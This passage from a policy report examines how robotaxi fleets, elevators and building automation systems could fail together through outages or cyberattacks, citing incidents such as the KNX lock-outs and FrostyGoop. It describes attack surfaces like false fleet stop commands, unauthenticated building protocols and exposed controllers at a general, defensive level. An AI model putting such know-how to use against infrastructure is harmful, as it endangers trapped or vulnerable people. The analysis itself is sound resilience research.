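Tandon and colleagues collected other cases from public records and news reports. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a shooting and obstructed an ambulance. The shooting killed three people and sent 14 to the hospital, but the researchers do not attribute any of the deaths to the delay. During severe weather in the same city in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Readers cannot infer from these cases how often such incidents occur, because the collection includes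 only reported failures.

Operators' crash statistics leave out harm such as a robotaxi delaying an ambulance, because the car hasn't hit anyone. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses, and also reports Waymo's claim that its cars cause far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Both can be true, and a mass stoppage would mainly add to the harm that crash statistics don't count.

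Several proposals from 2026 would change how cars behave after they stop. Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognize police officers and firefighters, follow their gestures and spoken instructions, and accept guidance from a human during an incident. Cars that obey such instructions would clear a street faster, but they would also need a way to tell a firefighter from an impostor, since language models have followed misleading roadside signs in tests. Kröger and Brettin want regulators to write the missing rules for moving a stranded car, including when a partly damaged one may drive to a better place. Pho (2026) reports in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* on a proposal for federal standards intended to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

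### Stopping a fleet on purpose

If somebody hijacked a fleet, the authorities would want to stop it. The players in RAND's exercise wanted this too, but did not know which systems anyone could stop, or how. There are at least three possible commands for robotaxis, and each leaves some danger.

| Command to the fleet | What it achieves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Ends the risk that a moving car hits someone | Blocked lanes, rear-end collisions, passengers stranded in traffic |
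| Pull over at the next safe place | Keeps most lanes open | Cars keep moving for a time, and must still be able to drive properly |
| Return to the depot | Clears the streets | Roads and depots must be usable, and cars move for longest |

Waymo used a mixture of the last two in San Francisco, and it went slowly. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) includes the mayor's text messages with the company's chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 8:24 p.m., about two and a half hours after Waymo suspended its service, Mawakana wrote that all the cars had pulled over or were heading back. She said that crews had cleared the places the mayor had reported before 7 p.m., but that nobody had told him. The blackout also affected the places the cars were supposed to return to. Waymo had started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power.

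A recall at that speed may be good enough after a power cut, but it would be far too slow against an attacker who was steering cars into people. An immediate stop would then probably be worth the blocked roads. An operator may have to choose between a recall and an immediate stop before it knows which kind of emergency it faces. Stopping one district at a time would limit the obstruction, but it would leave cars moving in the other districts, possibly under the attacker's control.

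An attacker could also send a false stop command, and a car's collision checks would not block it, because they normally permit braking. If the account of the Baidu engineer is correct, one employee stopped at least 100 cars. Requiring a second person to approve any command to many cars might have prevented this. Such a rule causes little trouble on an ordinary day but could waste valuable seconds during a hijacking.

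Designers can also limit what a false command would do. A car ordered to stop could first leave a railroad crossing, tunnel or fast lane. But that requires the driving software to interpret the order, and an attacker who had altered the software could make the car ignore it. A separate receiver connected directly to the brakes would work even then, but it would stop the car even on a crossing. Neither design handles both a false command and a hijacked car well, so an operator might want one command that lets the car reach a safer place first, for common emergencies, and a much more closely guarded one that applies the brakes directly, for a hijacking.

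A slower way for regulators to shut cars down is to issue a legal order to the company. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports a November 17 order, which Waymo linked to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Such an order can take cars off one type of road and leave the rest of the service running. The company can comply only if it controls its cars, so an order would be of little use once an attacker had taken control.

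### Clearing the streets

After a mass stop, somebody has to move the cars that cannot move themselves. San Francisco's fire department says its crews first approach a stopped car and try hand signals. If those fail, they contact the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so a firefighter can drive it away. This may be acceptable for one car, but every step takes a crew member away from the emergency, and the last two depend on the company answering.

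California tightened its rules after the outage. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), issued on April 28, sets out three requirements that bear on a mass stoppage:

- Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.
- Emergency crews must have access to a manual override, which lets them take control of a car.
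- Local emergency officials can declare an exclusion zone, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.

The emergency response provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Three days later, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks, and stalled Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock. In a letter to the state, Mayor Lurie cited reports that the manual overrides "did not work as designed," according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The letter is not a technical finding, and the state phased in some of its new rules over several months, but the reports raise doubt about whether the overrides would work on a worse night.

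The two-minute deadline for exclusion zones applies to the company's instruction to its cars, and the cars may take longer to leave. A car waiting for a remote assistant, or stuck behind one that is, cannot leave. The zones should work best when officials declare them early, while traffic is still moving. In a large emergency, the zones could also push hundreds of cars onto surrounding streets that ambulances may need. Because the messages declaring a zone come from outside the company, both the sender and the company have to protect the channel against false ones.

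Towing is slower still. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator has ten recovery crews in a city and each crew needs 30 minutes per car. They could clear 64 cars in a little over three hours, but 800 would take 40 hours, and congestion would delay the crews further. A fleet can therefore recover quickly only if almost all its cars can drive away by themselves, as they did in San Francisco. A defective update or a hijacking might take that ability away.

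San Francisco has asked the state to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans, consult local agencies about them, and test them in tabletop and, where requested, on-road exercises. These requirements would increase with fleet size. Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that, after the blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Banning the cars during emergencies would be simpler, but Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, objected to this as a permanent solution because people such as hospital technicians may depend on the cars to get to work.

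A useful drill would have to include the failures that happened together in December: dark traffic signals, busy phone lines, a depot without power and a fire on a blocked street. It would also have to account for the fire department's other work during a power cut, such as rescuing people from stopped elevators, which a crew can't do while it is moving a robotaxi.

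## What software can and cannot make an elevator do

An elevator usually responds to a fault by stopping, as a driverless car does. People inside a stopped elevator usually need help to get out. Software can easily stop an elevator, but making one move dangerously is much harder because several of the protections work without the controller.

### How a traction elevator moves

Most elevators in tall buildings are traction elevators. Steel ropes run from the car up over a grooved wheel, the sheave, and down to a counterweight. A motor turns the sheave, and friction between the grooves and the ropes moves the car. The counterweight normally weighs as much as the empty car plus roughly half its maximum load, so the motor lifts only the difference in weight between the two sides. A brake holds the sheave still at each floor. The controller sets the motor's speed and controls when the brake releases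 and the doors open.

A runaway elevator often goes up because of its counterweight. If an empty car weighs 1,000 kg, its counterweight weighs 1,500 kg, and the motor and brake both release, the counterweight sinks and pulls the car upward at about a fifth of the acceleration of free fall, ignoring friction. A heavily loaded car would go down instead. The car would fall freely only if the ropes broke or came loose, and a computer has no direct way to cause that.

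A computer may be able to make an elevator car go too fast. One assumption behind elevator standards, according to a technical report from the international standards body, ISO (2004), is that a car's speed is linked to the frequency of the electricity supply. Many modern elevators, however, have a frequency converter, which generates a separate frequency for the motor. This makes the ride smoother, but it also means that electronics inside the building set the speed.

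### Protections against a dangerous movement

ISO 8100-1, the main ISO safety standard for elevators (ISO, 2019), sets out precautions against free fall, excessive speed, unintended movement, and creeping, which is a slow drift of the car. These precautions rely on several devices.

A lock on each landing door keeps it shut unless the car is there. Switches on the locks and on other safety devices form a circuit called the safety chain, and the motor gets power only while every switch is closed. If a landing door opens while the car is moving, its switch breaks the circuit and the elevator stops, even if the controller is commanding it to keep moving. In the traditional design, the chain consists of wires and contacts, so it has no program for an attacker to alter.

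Electricity holds an elevator's brake open against strong springs. When the power fails, the springs close the brake.

The overspeed governor is a pulley with its own thin rope, which moves with the car. If the car exceeds a preset speed above its normal maximum, the governor grips this rope, and the rope pulls on the safety gear, a set of jaws or wedges on the car that then clamp onto the steel guide rails. A mechanical governor and safety gear need no electricity, and they still work if the main ropes break.

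Tanno, in *Understanding the Requirements of the New EN-81 Standards*, goes through the European rules of 2014 for these devices, EN 81-20 and the accompanying test standard EN 81-50. A laboratory must test a governor at least twice at 0.9 to 1 times the acceleration of free fall. For instantaneous safety gears, the type that grips almost at once, the largest mass of car and load that a pair may protect is

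M = 2K / (2gh)

where K is the energy one gear absorbs in the test, g the acceleration of gravity and h the distance of the fall. The 2 on top apparently counts the two gears on a car. The 2 underneath is a safety factor, which limits the pair to half the mass it could stop according to the test.

A car running away upward also needs protection. The governor can trigger an upward-acting safety gear or a rope brake, which clamps the ropes. The device has to stop the car or slow it enough for the buffer under the counterweight to absorb the impact. Buffers are springs or oil-filled cylinders at the bottom of the shaft, and they are the last protection if a car or counterweight travels too far.

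Tanno considers a car that leaves the floor with its doors open more dangerous than one that goes up too fast, because somebody may be stepping through the doorway. Protection against this movement must detect it within 150 to 200 mm and stop the car within 1,200 mm. In the tests, the car may not decelerate at more than 1 g, the acceleration of free fall.

These limits leave little time. The empty car in the example above would travel 200 mm in 0.45 seconds, reaching 0.9 meters per second. If the brake then took 0.5 seconds to grip, it would have to slow the car at about 0.6 g to stop it within 1,200 mm. If it took 0.6 seconds, it would need almost 2 g, which is over the limit. Tanno calls the 1,200 mm requirement slightly optimistic for some electrically triggered systems, because the sensor, the signal and the moving parts each add a delay.

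The open-door rule also has gaps. It covers any single failure of the elevator's machine or drive control, but excludes broken ropes and a sudden loss of friction between ropes and sheave. If the ropes slip, brakes on the sheave can't stop the car, however many there are. Tanno adds that the people responsible for an elevator often don't know whether it has a spare brake or needs all of them for an ordinary stop. He blames slipping ropes on poor design and maintenance, and says that engineers have on average only 12 minutes to check an elevator. Ropes wear at different rates in different buildings, so these hazards are unlikely to cause a coordinated failure by themselves.

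### Can a hacked elevator fall?

In an interview republished by BCI Media Group, Petteri Rantanen, chief information security officer of the elevator manufacturer KONE, concedes that hackers can break into anything on a digital network. But he says that physical controls prevent the kind of fall seen in movies. Rantanen cites no tests, and KONE has a commercial interest in elevators being seen as safe. Still, the way the machinery works supports him wherever the governor and safety gear are mechanical, because a false command could not break the ropes or keep the safety gear's jaws from closing on the rails.

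Matthias Springer, a security expert at the German testing company TÜV NORD, sounds more alarmed. He told TÜV NORD (2023) that hackers could in theory change an elevator's speed, block its doors, open them while the car is moving, or stop it between floors. His list is compatible with Rantanen's claim, because it describes commands a corrupted controller might send. A higher speed should trip the governor, and an opened door should break the safety chain, either of which would stop the car between floors.

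A stop by the safety gear is rougher than an ordinary one and takes longer to undo, because a mechanic has to free the car from the rails and inspect it. The friction parts may also need replacing. According to Tanno, EN 81-50 requires one set to survive only three test stops, or two on elevators faster than 4 meters per second, and the tests after installation may use up one or two of those. Some sets last far longer, such as one manufacturer's safety gear that made 121 drops at a trade fair without losing performance. If corrupted controllers drove hundreds of elevators too fast and every governor worked perfectly, a city's mechanics would still have weeks of work.

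The claim that an elevator cannot fall also does not cover movement with open doors. A conventional friction governor cannot detect that movement, because the car may still be moving slowly when it crushes someone. Some governors have an extra device that can. More often, Tanno writes, a safety circuit provides the protection by switching off an electromagnet when the car leaves the landing with its doors open. Such a circuit may contain no software, but it is electrical, so the argument about jaws and rails does not apply to it. Its safety depends on whether the controller can affect the circuit.

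### Safety devices that run software

Some newer elevators have digital governors and safety gears. In Maintworld's *Do Lifts Need to Be Protected Against Cyber-Attacks?*, Thomas Schröder of the German testing company TÜV SÜD warns that tampering with such devices may deactivate a safety function, for example by keeping the governor from tripping. Rantanen's argument therefore does not automatically apply to these elevators. Their makers need to show that an attacker who controls the network cannot change the safety device's program or settings.

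The main standard for this equipment is ISO's *Lifts (elevators), escalators and moving walks* (ISO 22201-1, 2017). It assigns each electronic safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 3, with higher levels requiring greater reliability. It also specifies the safe state that the device must bring about for each function, and how the manufacturer must develop and validate the hardware and software.

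Three features of the standard limit what compliance proves. The elevator's designers need not consider the failure of an electrical safety device that meets all the relevant requirements. The standard does not use the concept of fail-safe design, which it describes as suitable for fairly simple equipment with well-understood failures. It also excludes malevolent security threats from its scope. A SIL 3 governor should therefore be very reliable against random faults and programming mistakes, but its rating is not evidence that it would stay safe if an attacker rewrote its software.

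Security levels are a separate scale that describes how skilled and determined an attacker the equipment should withstand. Schröder (2024), in *Prioritizing Cybersecurity*, warns against confusing the two scales, since a component with a high SIL doesn't necessarily have a high security level. The difference matters most when many elevators contain the same device, because one stolen update key might work on all of them.

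Data protection became a concern for elevator safety only fairly recently. *Cybersecurity Best Practices*, by Brinkman and Blackaby, summarizes a 2019 guideline from the National Elevator Industry, an American trade association. It explains that the American safety code, ASME A17.1, had relied on physical devices and the safety chain, and that data protection was never a major concern because most elevators did not communicate beyond their machine rooms. With internet connections and software-based safety systems, data may now be part of a safety function.

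Mechanical protections are probably still the norm. Maintworld suggests that in many of Germany's roughly 800,000 monitored elevators, the emergency call and the control system may be the only digital parts that a cyberattack could affect. An attacker could not switch off the governor in those elevators, but could still trap someone and block their call for help.

### Safety, essential and alarm functions

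ISO 8102-20, *Electrical requirements for lifts, escalators and moving walks* (2022), was the first international standard on elevator cybersecurity. It sets minimum requirements for three groups of functions, which it calls domains. The table lists the domains alongside TÜV SÜD's account in Maintworld of what tampering could cause.

| Domain | Examples | What tampering could cause |
|---|---|---|
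| Safety | Digital governors and safety gears | A protection that no longer works when the car needs it |
| Essential | Control system, frequency converter, door controllers | Dangerous door movements, or a car that stops above or below the floor so that people trip |
| Alarm | Emergency call system | A trapped passenger's call that reaches nobody, or a stranger listening in |

Another group, for functions such as advertising screens, needs no security level. A 2026 draft of the standard keeps this division but renames the safety domain "SIL-rated".

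Liftinstituut, a certification company, says the standard requires security level 3 for safety functions but only level 1 for alarm functions. Brinkman and Blackaby describe level 1 as protection against unintentional misuse and casual attackers with little skill. A capable criminal or an AI agent like those AISI tested would be far more skilled than such attackers.

For a single elevator, the lower level is defensible. A broken emergency line harms nobody while the elevator works, and a passenger with a phone can call someone else. The alarm matters much more in a coordinated failure, because attackers could stop elevators through the essential domain and block emergency calls through the alarm domain without touching a safety function. A manufacturer that assessed each domain separately might rate both risks as moderate and miss how much worse they are together.

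The door and leveling faults can injure people directly. A badly leveled car leaves a step at the threshold, where an older person may trip and break a hip. But passengers would soon notice, and somebody would take the elevator out of service. These faults can hurt only people who are getting in or out, whereas a stop traps everyone riding at the time.

### What remote connections add

Most newly installed elevators exchange data online with manufacturers, maintenance companies and building management systems, according to Schröder. TÜV NORD describes connections that let a company restart the control software, do some of the servicing and operate the elevator remotely. Restarting a stuck controller this way may free a passenger sooner than sending a mechanic, but anyone who took over the service could use the same connection.

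The number of elevators that fail together would depend on how many share the same service. The Olive Press (2025) reports that one company in Madrid, Fain Ascensores, maintains 60,000 elevators, more than six times the combined robotaxi fleets of Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide. Fain may not be able to command all of them remotely, since a maintenance company usually looks after equipment of various makes and ages. If a company of that size could restart or stop most of its elevators from one account, far more machines would depend on it than on any robotaxi operator of 2026.

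Software can also reach elevators that have no permanent connection, because mechanics plug laptops and other service tools into them. Under the American guideline, designers should treat these tools as untrusted. A mechanic uses the same laptop in many buildings, so it can spread a fault or a malicious program among elevators that share no network. This would be slower than an over-the-air update, and the elevators would fail together only if the program was set to act on a common trigger.

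Software updates carry the same kinds of risk in elevators as in cars. ISO's draft *Electrical requirements for lifts, escalators and moving walks* (2026) treats settings as software, and it treats changing a setting as new software development if nobody has evaluated the effect of the change. These rules would close the kind of loophole that let CrowdStrike's faulty file skip staged release. The draft also has sections on protecting people during an update and on recovering when an update fails its checks.

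Robots are a newer reason for connecting an elevator. A delivery robot that cannot press buttons needs a data link to call the car, choose a floor and keep the doors open while it rolls in. A cautious design lets the robot do only what a passenger can do with the buttons. With that limit, false requests could send cars to the wrong floors or keep them busy, but could not change their speed or bypass a door lock. The link is more dangerous if the controller also accepts maintenance commands through it.

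Springer points out that elevators increasingly share networks with access control, air conditioning and fire protection, so someone who hacked an elevator might be able to disrupt those systems too.

### Firefighters' service

During a fire, elevators must stop responding to ordinary passengers. In a typical American building, a key switch in the lobby or a signal from certain smoke detectors recalls the cars to a chosen floor, where they open their doors and wait. A firefighter can then use a key inside a car to take control of it, and the car no longer responds to calls from the landings. The override replaces normal control of where the car goes, but the brake, governor and safety gear still protect it.

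The controller's software normally carries out these instructions, so a defective or malicious program might fail to carry them out. Brinkman and Blackaby report that the industry's earlier worries about data were mostly about cases where someone had changed the fire service software and the elevator behaved differently, but no record showed what had changed. That could happen without an attacker, and the building's owner might not notice until a fire or a drill.

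A failed recall could leave passengers riding toward the fire and force firefighters to carry their equipment up the stairs. A false recall is much less dangerous, because the cars go to a landing and open their doors. People on upper floors would have to use the stairs, which some cannot do, but few would be stuck inside a car. The American guideline covers data connections between elevators and fire safety systems, but exempts physically isolated wires. Such a wire can carry a simple recall signal without giving the fire system, or an intruder in it, any other influence over the elevator.

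### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. An official Spanish report later found a technical cause. In elevators without backup power, springs closed the brakes wherever the cars were. This was a common-cause failure of elevators of every make. The protections worked as intended, but they left people stuck between floors.

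Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, announced at about 5 p.m. that power had returned to parts of several regions. By 10:55 p.m. Spain had recovered 55 percent of its supply. Torices (2025), a journalist in Madrid, wrote that evening that thousands of people, possibly tens of thousands, had been trapped in elevators for long periods or several hours.

His figure is an estimate, since the official counts include only people who reached the emergency services. They are also far smaller:

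- Madrid's emergency center handled 287 cases of people trapped in elevators between 12:30 and 4:30 p.m., according to Torices. NDTV's *286 Rescue Ops Carried Out From Madrid Elevators During Blackout In Spain* (2025) gives almost the same number, from the head of the regional government.
- Barcelona's fire department had taken 388 calls by late afternoon, about 90 percent of them about elevators, and had responded to 150, as Ara's *More than 600 reports of people trapped in elevators* (2025) reported.
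- In Valencia province firefighters received more than 70 calls and had to free people in about 55 buildings, according to Comarcal CV. Maintenance companies or residents dealt with the rest.

Even the official counts differ. The regional government's annual review (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026) counts 208 operations by its fire service that day, most of them to free people from elevators. A data report by the same service, also from Comunidad de Madrid, lists 280. MiraCorredor gives 370 interventions of all kinds up to 7 a.m. the next day. The capital has a separate fire service, so none of these figures covers every rescue in the region. All of them are far above the regional service's 2025 average of 57 operations a day.

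The true national total depends on what share of elevators were carrying passengers when the power failed. If it was 1 in 50, an assumed figure, people would have been trapped in 1,200 of Fain's 60,000 elevators, and the total for all companies could easily have been in the thousands. If it was 1 in 500, people would have been trapped in only 120 of Fain's elevators.

Rescue was slow because so many people needed it at once. Barcelona's firefighters had responded to 150 calls by about 5 p.m., or roughly 33 an hour if they began as soon as the power failed. At that rate, the remaining 238 calls would have taken seven more hours, although some people must have got out when the power returned. Elevator World's *Historic Spain and Portugal Power Outage Affects Elevators* (2025) says the city gave priority to places such as healthcare centers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that police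 in Portugal put more officers on duty to help people, including those in elevators.

The known harm to trapped passengers was small. Madrid's emergency center reported no serious incidents in the first four hours, and Torices says the same of Andalusia, Spain's most populous region. These early reports could not include anyone rescuers had not yet reached, but they suggest that most people can endure a few hours in a stopped elevator in mild weather. The same wait would be more dangerous in a heat wave or for someone who needed medicine.

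Stopped elevators also affected people who were not inside them. Málaga's city government responded to more than 100 incidents, mostly to free trapped passengers, help people climb the stairs to their homes, or take patients on home ventilators to the hospital (Ayuntamiento de Málaga, 2025). In Madrid, requests to help people with breathing problems outnumbered elevator rescues, 452 to 287. If an attack stopped the elevators and left the power on, a tenth-floor patient's ventilator would still run, but an ambulance crew would have to carry the patient down the stairs in any other emergency.

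### Entrapment by an attack

A cyberattack on elevators would probably trap fewer people than a national blackout, because it would affect only the makes or maintenance services the attacker had broken into. The people it trapped would usually still have light and a working mobile network. During the blackout in Spain, by contrast, Fain's mechanics had to find and free passengers while the company's communications were failing.

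An attack could be worse than a power cut in some ways. Many elevators can restart without a mechanic when electricity returns, but a corrupted controller may need new software before anyone can trust it. Some elevators have a battery that takes the car to the nearest floor during a power cut, but this would help little if the corrupted controller controlled that maneuver. Springer's worst case, which he presents as hypothetical, is an attack that stops every elevator in a skyscraper and disables the emergency calls, so that rescuers do not know where people are trapped.

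Rescuers could still search the building and free people, as Madrid's firefighters did during the blackout. Cutting an elevator's power closes its brake and stops the controller from driving the motor. The rescue would then be limited mainly by the number of skilled workers. If 1,000 elevators each held at least one person, and 100 two-person teams needed 45 minutes per rescue, including travel, the last passengers would get out after seven and a half hours. If emergency calls also failed, the teams would have to check empty elevators too. If 1 stopped elevator in 50 held a passenger, they would check about 50 elevators for each one they needed to open.

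Adding a separate alarm would therefore save more time than repairing the controller faster. The alarm could have its own battery and a mobile connection that did not pass through the controller or the maintenance company's servers. It would fail if the mobile network went down, but an attacker trying to stop the elevators and keep passengers from calling for help would have to break into two systems instead of one.

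## Heating, ventilation, doors and fire systems

Stopping is the safe response to most faults in a car or an elevator, but many building services have no equivalent. A building without heating keeps getting colder, and an operating room needs clean air for as long as the operation lasts. Exit doors are safest for the people inside when they are unlocked, but a door that unlocks at every fault also lets in anyone outside. The harm from a failure therefore depends on the service, how long the failure lasts and which protections work without the control network.

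### From the sensor to the cloud

A building automation system usually has four layers. The field devices at the bottom are sensors and the small motors that open ventilation dampers. Controllers above them hold each room at its setpoint, the temperature staff have chosen. A supervisor, which is the central server or workstation, stores the setpoints and schedules and collects alarms. Some owners add a cloud service for remote management.

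A controller can normally keep running on its last settings if the layers above it fail, so losing the cloud service for a day may cause nothing worse than a missed alarm. A false command is more serious because the controller will usually carry it out, and a command from the cloud can reach many buildings.

The risk from a break-in at a manufacturer depends on whether its devices are controlled locally or through its servers. On October 18, 2026, the Austrian smart-home company Loxone discovered an intrusion into its internal systems. Computertrends' *Výrobce chytrých zařízení Loxone napadli hackeři* (2026) reports that, according to the company, its home controllers run locally with their own passwords and the intruders had not touched them. The attackers claimed to have taken 201.6 GB of data. If Loxone is right, they gained nothing that would let them switch off a customer's heating.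 A manufacturer that routed every command through its servers could not give the same assurance.

Contractors are another way into a building's systems. Schwartz warns in *Connected systems, connected consequences* that they often keep privileged remote access for maintenance. He works for a cybersecurity firm, but he also cites a 2025 British government survey in which only 14 percent of businesses formally reviewed the security risks of their immediate suppliers. The survey covered businesses in general, so it is weak evidence about building contractors.

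### Protocols that trusted every device

Equipment from different makers needs a common protocol, a set of rules for exchanging readings and commands. KNX is widespread in Europe, and BACnet is common in the United States. Devices using the original versions of these protocols generally obeyed any correctly formatted command without checking who had sent it. That was reasonable when every device was on a cable inside the building, because a stranger had to reach the cable to send a command.

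Later versions carried the same messages over internet protocols. *(In)security in building automation* (Brandstetter, 2017) points out that other networks can forward such messages, which greatly enlarges the attack surface. A sender no longer had to be in the building, and the equipment still accepted messages from any sender.

The secured versions, BACnet Secure Connect and KNX Secure, encrypt messages and make devices prove their identity. In BACnet Secure Connect, devices do this with certificates, which are digital credentials that the system can verify. *Vom „Smart“ zum „Secure Building“* (tab, 2026), which draws on information from a security company, explains that certificates can keep unknown or altered devices off the network and can protect remote maintenance better than a username and password.

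A certificate, like the signature on a car's update, shows only who sent a command. If an intruder took over the supervisor, controllers would still carry out its commands.

Owners with mixed equipment also need secured products from different makers to work together. In June 2026, more than 28 companies met in Prague to test this, and many of the tests covered certificate exchange, according to tab's *Internationale BACnet-Community testet die Zukunft vernetzter Gebäude* (2026). The organizers called the event a success. Owners still have to replace older controllers that cannot run the new protocol or keep them behind a protected gateway.

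### The KNX lock-outs

In October 2021, a German engineering firm asked the security company Limes Security for help with an office building it had equipped. According to Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021), the firm had lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers, about three-quarters of the building's devices. Attackers had erased the devices' functions and locked them with a password, using a feature meant to keep outsiders from reprogramming them.

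For several weeks, staff switched the lights on and off at the circuit breakers. Limes Security eventually recovered the password from one of the locked devices. The same password worked on the others, and the firm had the system running again within 30 minutes. If the attackers had set a different password on each device, the repair would have been much harder.

The attackers left no ransom note, and the devices kept no logs, so their purpose is unknown. Other buildings suffered similar attacks. A later news video, *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating*, put the number at 20 or more and described a technician who could no longer control heating or ventilation. In the cases that Limes Security described, the attackers took control from the owners but did not use it to put the equipment into a dangerous state. Robotaxis are likewise much easier to disable than to misuse.

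These buildings shared a way of installing equipment, though no single company or server connected them. One later victim believed that the attackers had come in through a temporary gateway that builders had installed and nobody had removed. Eberstaller, who investigated the attacks for Limes Security, remarks in *House of Br1cks* that the remedies are obvious to security experts, but that electricians install these systems. In its 2022 bulletin *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"*, the manufacturer ABB tells customers never to leave a KNX system directly reachable from the internet.

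CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency, passes on the KNX Association's recommendation that installers set the password themselves and give it to the building's owner. Each owner has to act on this, because the weakness is in the standard and a software patch can't remove it. Attacks have continued, and in July 2026 CISA added the weakness to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit (CISA, 2026).

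### How many systems are exposed

Researchers estimate how much building equipment is exposed to the internet by sending a harmless request to many addresses and counting the replies that look like building equipment. Scans by the company Alpha Strike Labs still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable KNX systems, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, according to Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026). The article takes the figure from Limes Security, which sells security services, and doesn't give the number of addresses scanned or the test for "potentially vulnerable".

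That is a count of systems, and a system may serve a family house or an office tower. The count may also include decoys, since Limes Security put a fake building system online to attract the attackers. But a scan misses every building that an intruder could enter through a contractor's account or the office network, so the number of buildings within an attacker's reach could be well above or below 16,000.

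In an older and broader count from 2024, the industrial security vendor Dragos reported more than 46,000 internet-exposed devices worldwide that use Modbus, a protocol common in factories and heating systems. Neither count measures what equipment the devices control, which largely determines what they can do to people.

### Heat and cold

A building that loses its heating cools quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly according to

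T(t) = T_out + (T_0 − T_out) e^(−t/τ)

where T_0 is the indoor temperature at the start, T_out the temperature outside and t the time since the heating stopped. The time constant τ is the heat that the building stores per degree, divided by the rate at which it loses heat per degree. Suppose it is 20°C inside and −5°C outside. With invented time constants of 60 hours for a heavy, well-insulated building and 24 hours for a light one, the formula gives these indoor temperatures:

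| Time without heating | Heavy building | Light building |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 17.6°C | 14.5°C |
| 12 hours | 15.5°C | 10.2°C |
| 24 hours | 11.8°C | 4.2°C |
| 48 hours | 6.2°C | −1.6°C |

Real buildings cool somewhat more slowly, because people, appliances and sunlight add heat. The World Health Organization recommends keeping homes at 18°C (64°F) or above. The two buildings fall below that after about five hours and two hours, respectively. Healthy adults can put on coats and wait far longer. Infants, older people and the sick have less time, but there are usually still hours to restore the heat or move them.

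On the night of January 22, 2024, attackers targeted the heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine. *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, 2024), a Dragos report based partly on information from Ukraine's security service, describes how they made the company's controllers report false measurements. The system then ran incorrectly, and customers lost their heating in freezing weather. The attackers did not try to destroy the controllers.

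Accounts of the outage's size differ. Graham and colleagues say the facility heated more than 600 apartment buildings. According to UNN's *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating* (2024), the city council counted 324 heating points that stopped at 2 a.m., 175 of which were working again by 9:30. Both can be right if some heating points serve more than one building. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* (2024) quotes the security service as saying that 600 households lost heat, but that would be fewer than two homes per heating point, which is hard to believe in a district of about 100,000 people.

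The Dragos report says the repair took almost two days, but most residents probably got their heating back sooner. UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored* quotes the company as saying that all the houses had heating again, apparently by the morning after the outage began. None of these accounts mentions deaths or injuries.

The intruders may have entered the company's network nine months before they cut the heating, and the defenders evidently did not stop them in that time.

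Poland faced a broader attack on December 29, 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by CERT Polska, the national team that investigates such incidents, describes coordinated attacks intended only to destroy. They targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged control equipment and the grid operator lost its remote connection, but the farms kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked the program meant to erase the computers' data.

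A second heating plant, which serves 50,000 residents, came closer to failing. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) first made the case public in August 2026. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but the operators reacted quickly, and residents kept their heating. CERT Polska attributes the break-in partly to a network configuration that it found was common among Polish organizations, so other sites may have had the same weakness.

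The attack in Poland, which struck dozens of sites in a day, is among the known attacks that most resemble a coordinated failure of physical equipment. Nobody lost heat or electricity, although the attackers had spent a long time inside the larger plant's network. Local equipment kept running without its remote connection. Machinery did stop at one plant, but staff were present there, and the outcome might have been worse in an unattended boiler room.

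Heating also fails when the electricity does. In Kyiv in January 2026, Russian attacks on the power grid shut down heating systems because their pumps and control boards need electricity, according to WGBH's *Ukrainians are sharing hacks online on how to survive winter power cuts* (2026). After one attack, nearly 6,000 homes had no heating. People without power cannot use electric heaters, which would still work if an attacker had disabled only the heating controls.

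Excess heat can kill too. In 2017, Hurricane Irma knocked out the air conditioning at a Florida nursing home, and twelve residents died. The failure was accidental and confined to one building, a hospital was nearby, and the staff had days to act. Even a slow, local failure can be deadly if the people affected are frail and nobody moves them.

Boilers and heaters have their own protections against dangerous temperatures. A typical boiler has a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure gets too high, and a separate limit switch that cuts off the burner if the water gets too hot. An intruder can change a setpoint over the network but can't adjust the valve's spring that way. These devices guard against explosions and fires, but they don't keep a building from getting cold.

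### Refrigeration attacks in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, attackers tampered with the temperatures of supermarket refrigeration systems that were reachable from the internet, according to Coker (2026) in *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks*. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems* cites a European Union statement that incidents had affected several member countries since October 11. The US Defense Department was treating freezer failures at military stores in August as suspected hacking. Reuters identified at least six affected stores but could not establish the cause.

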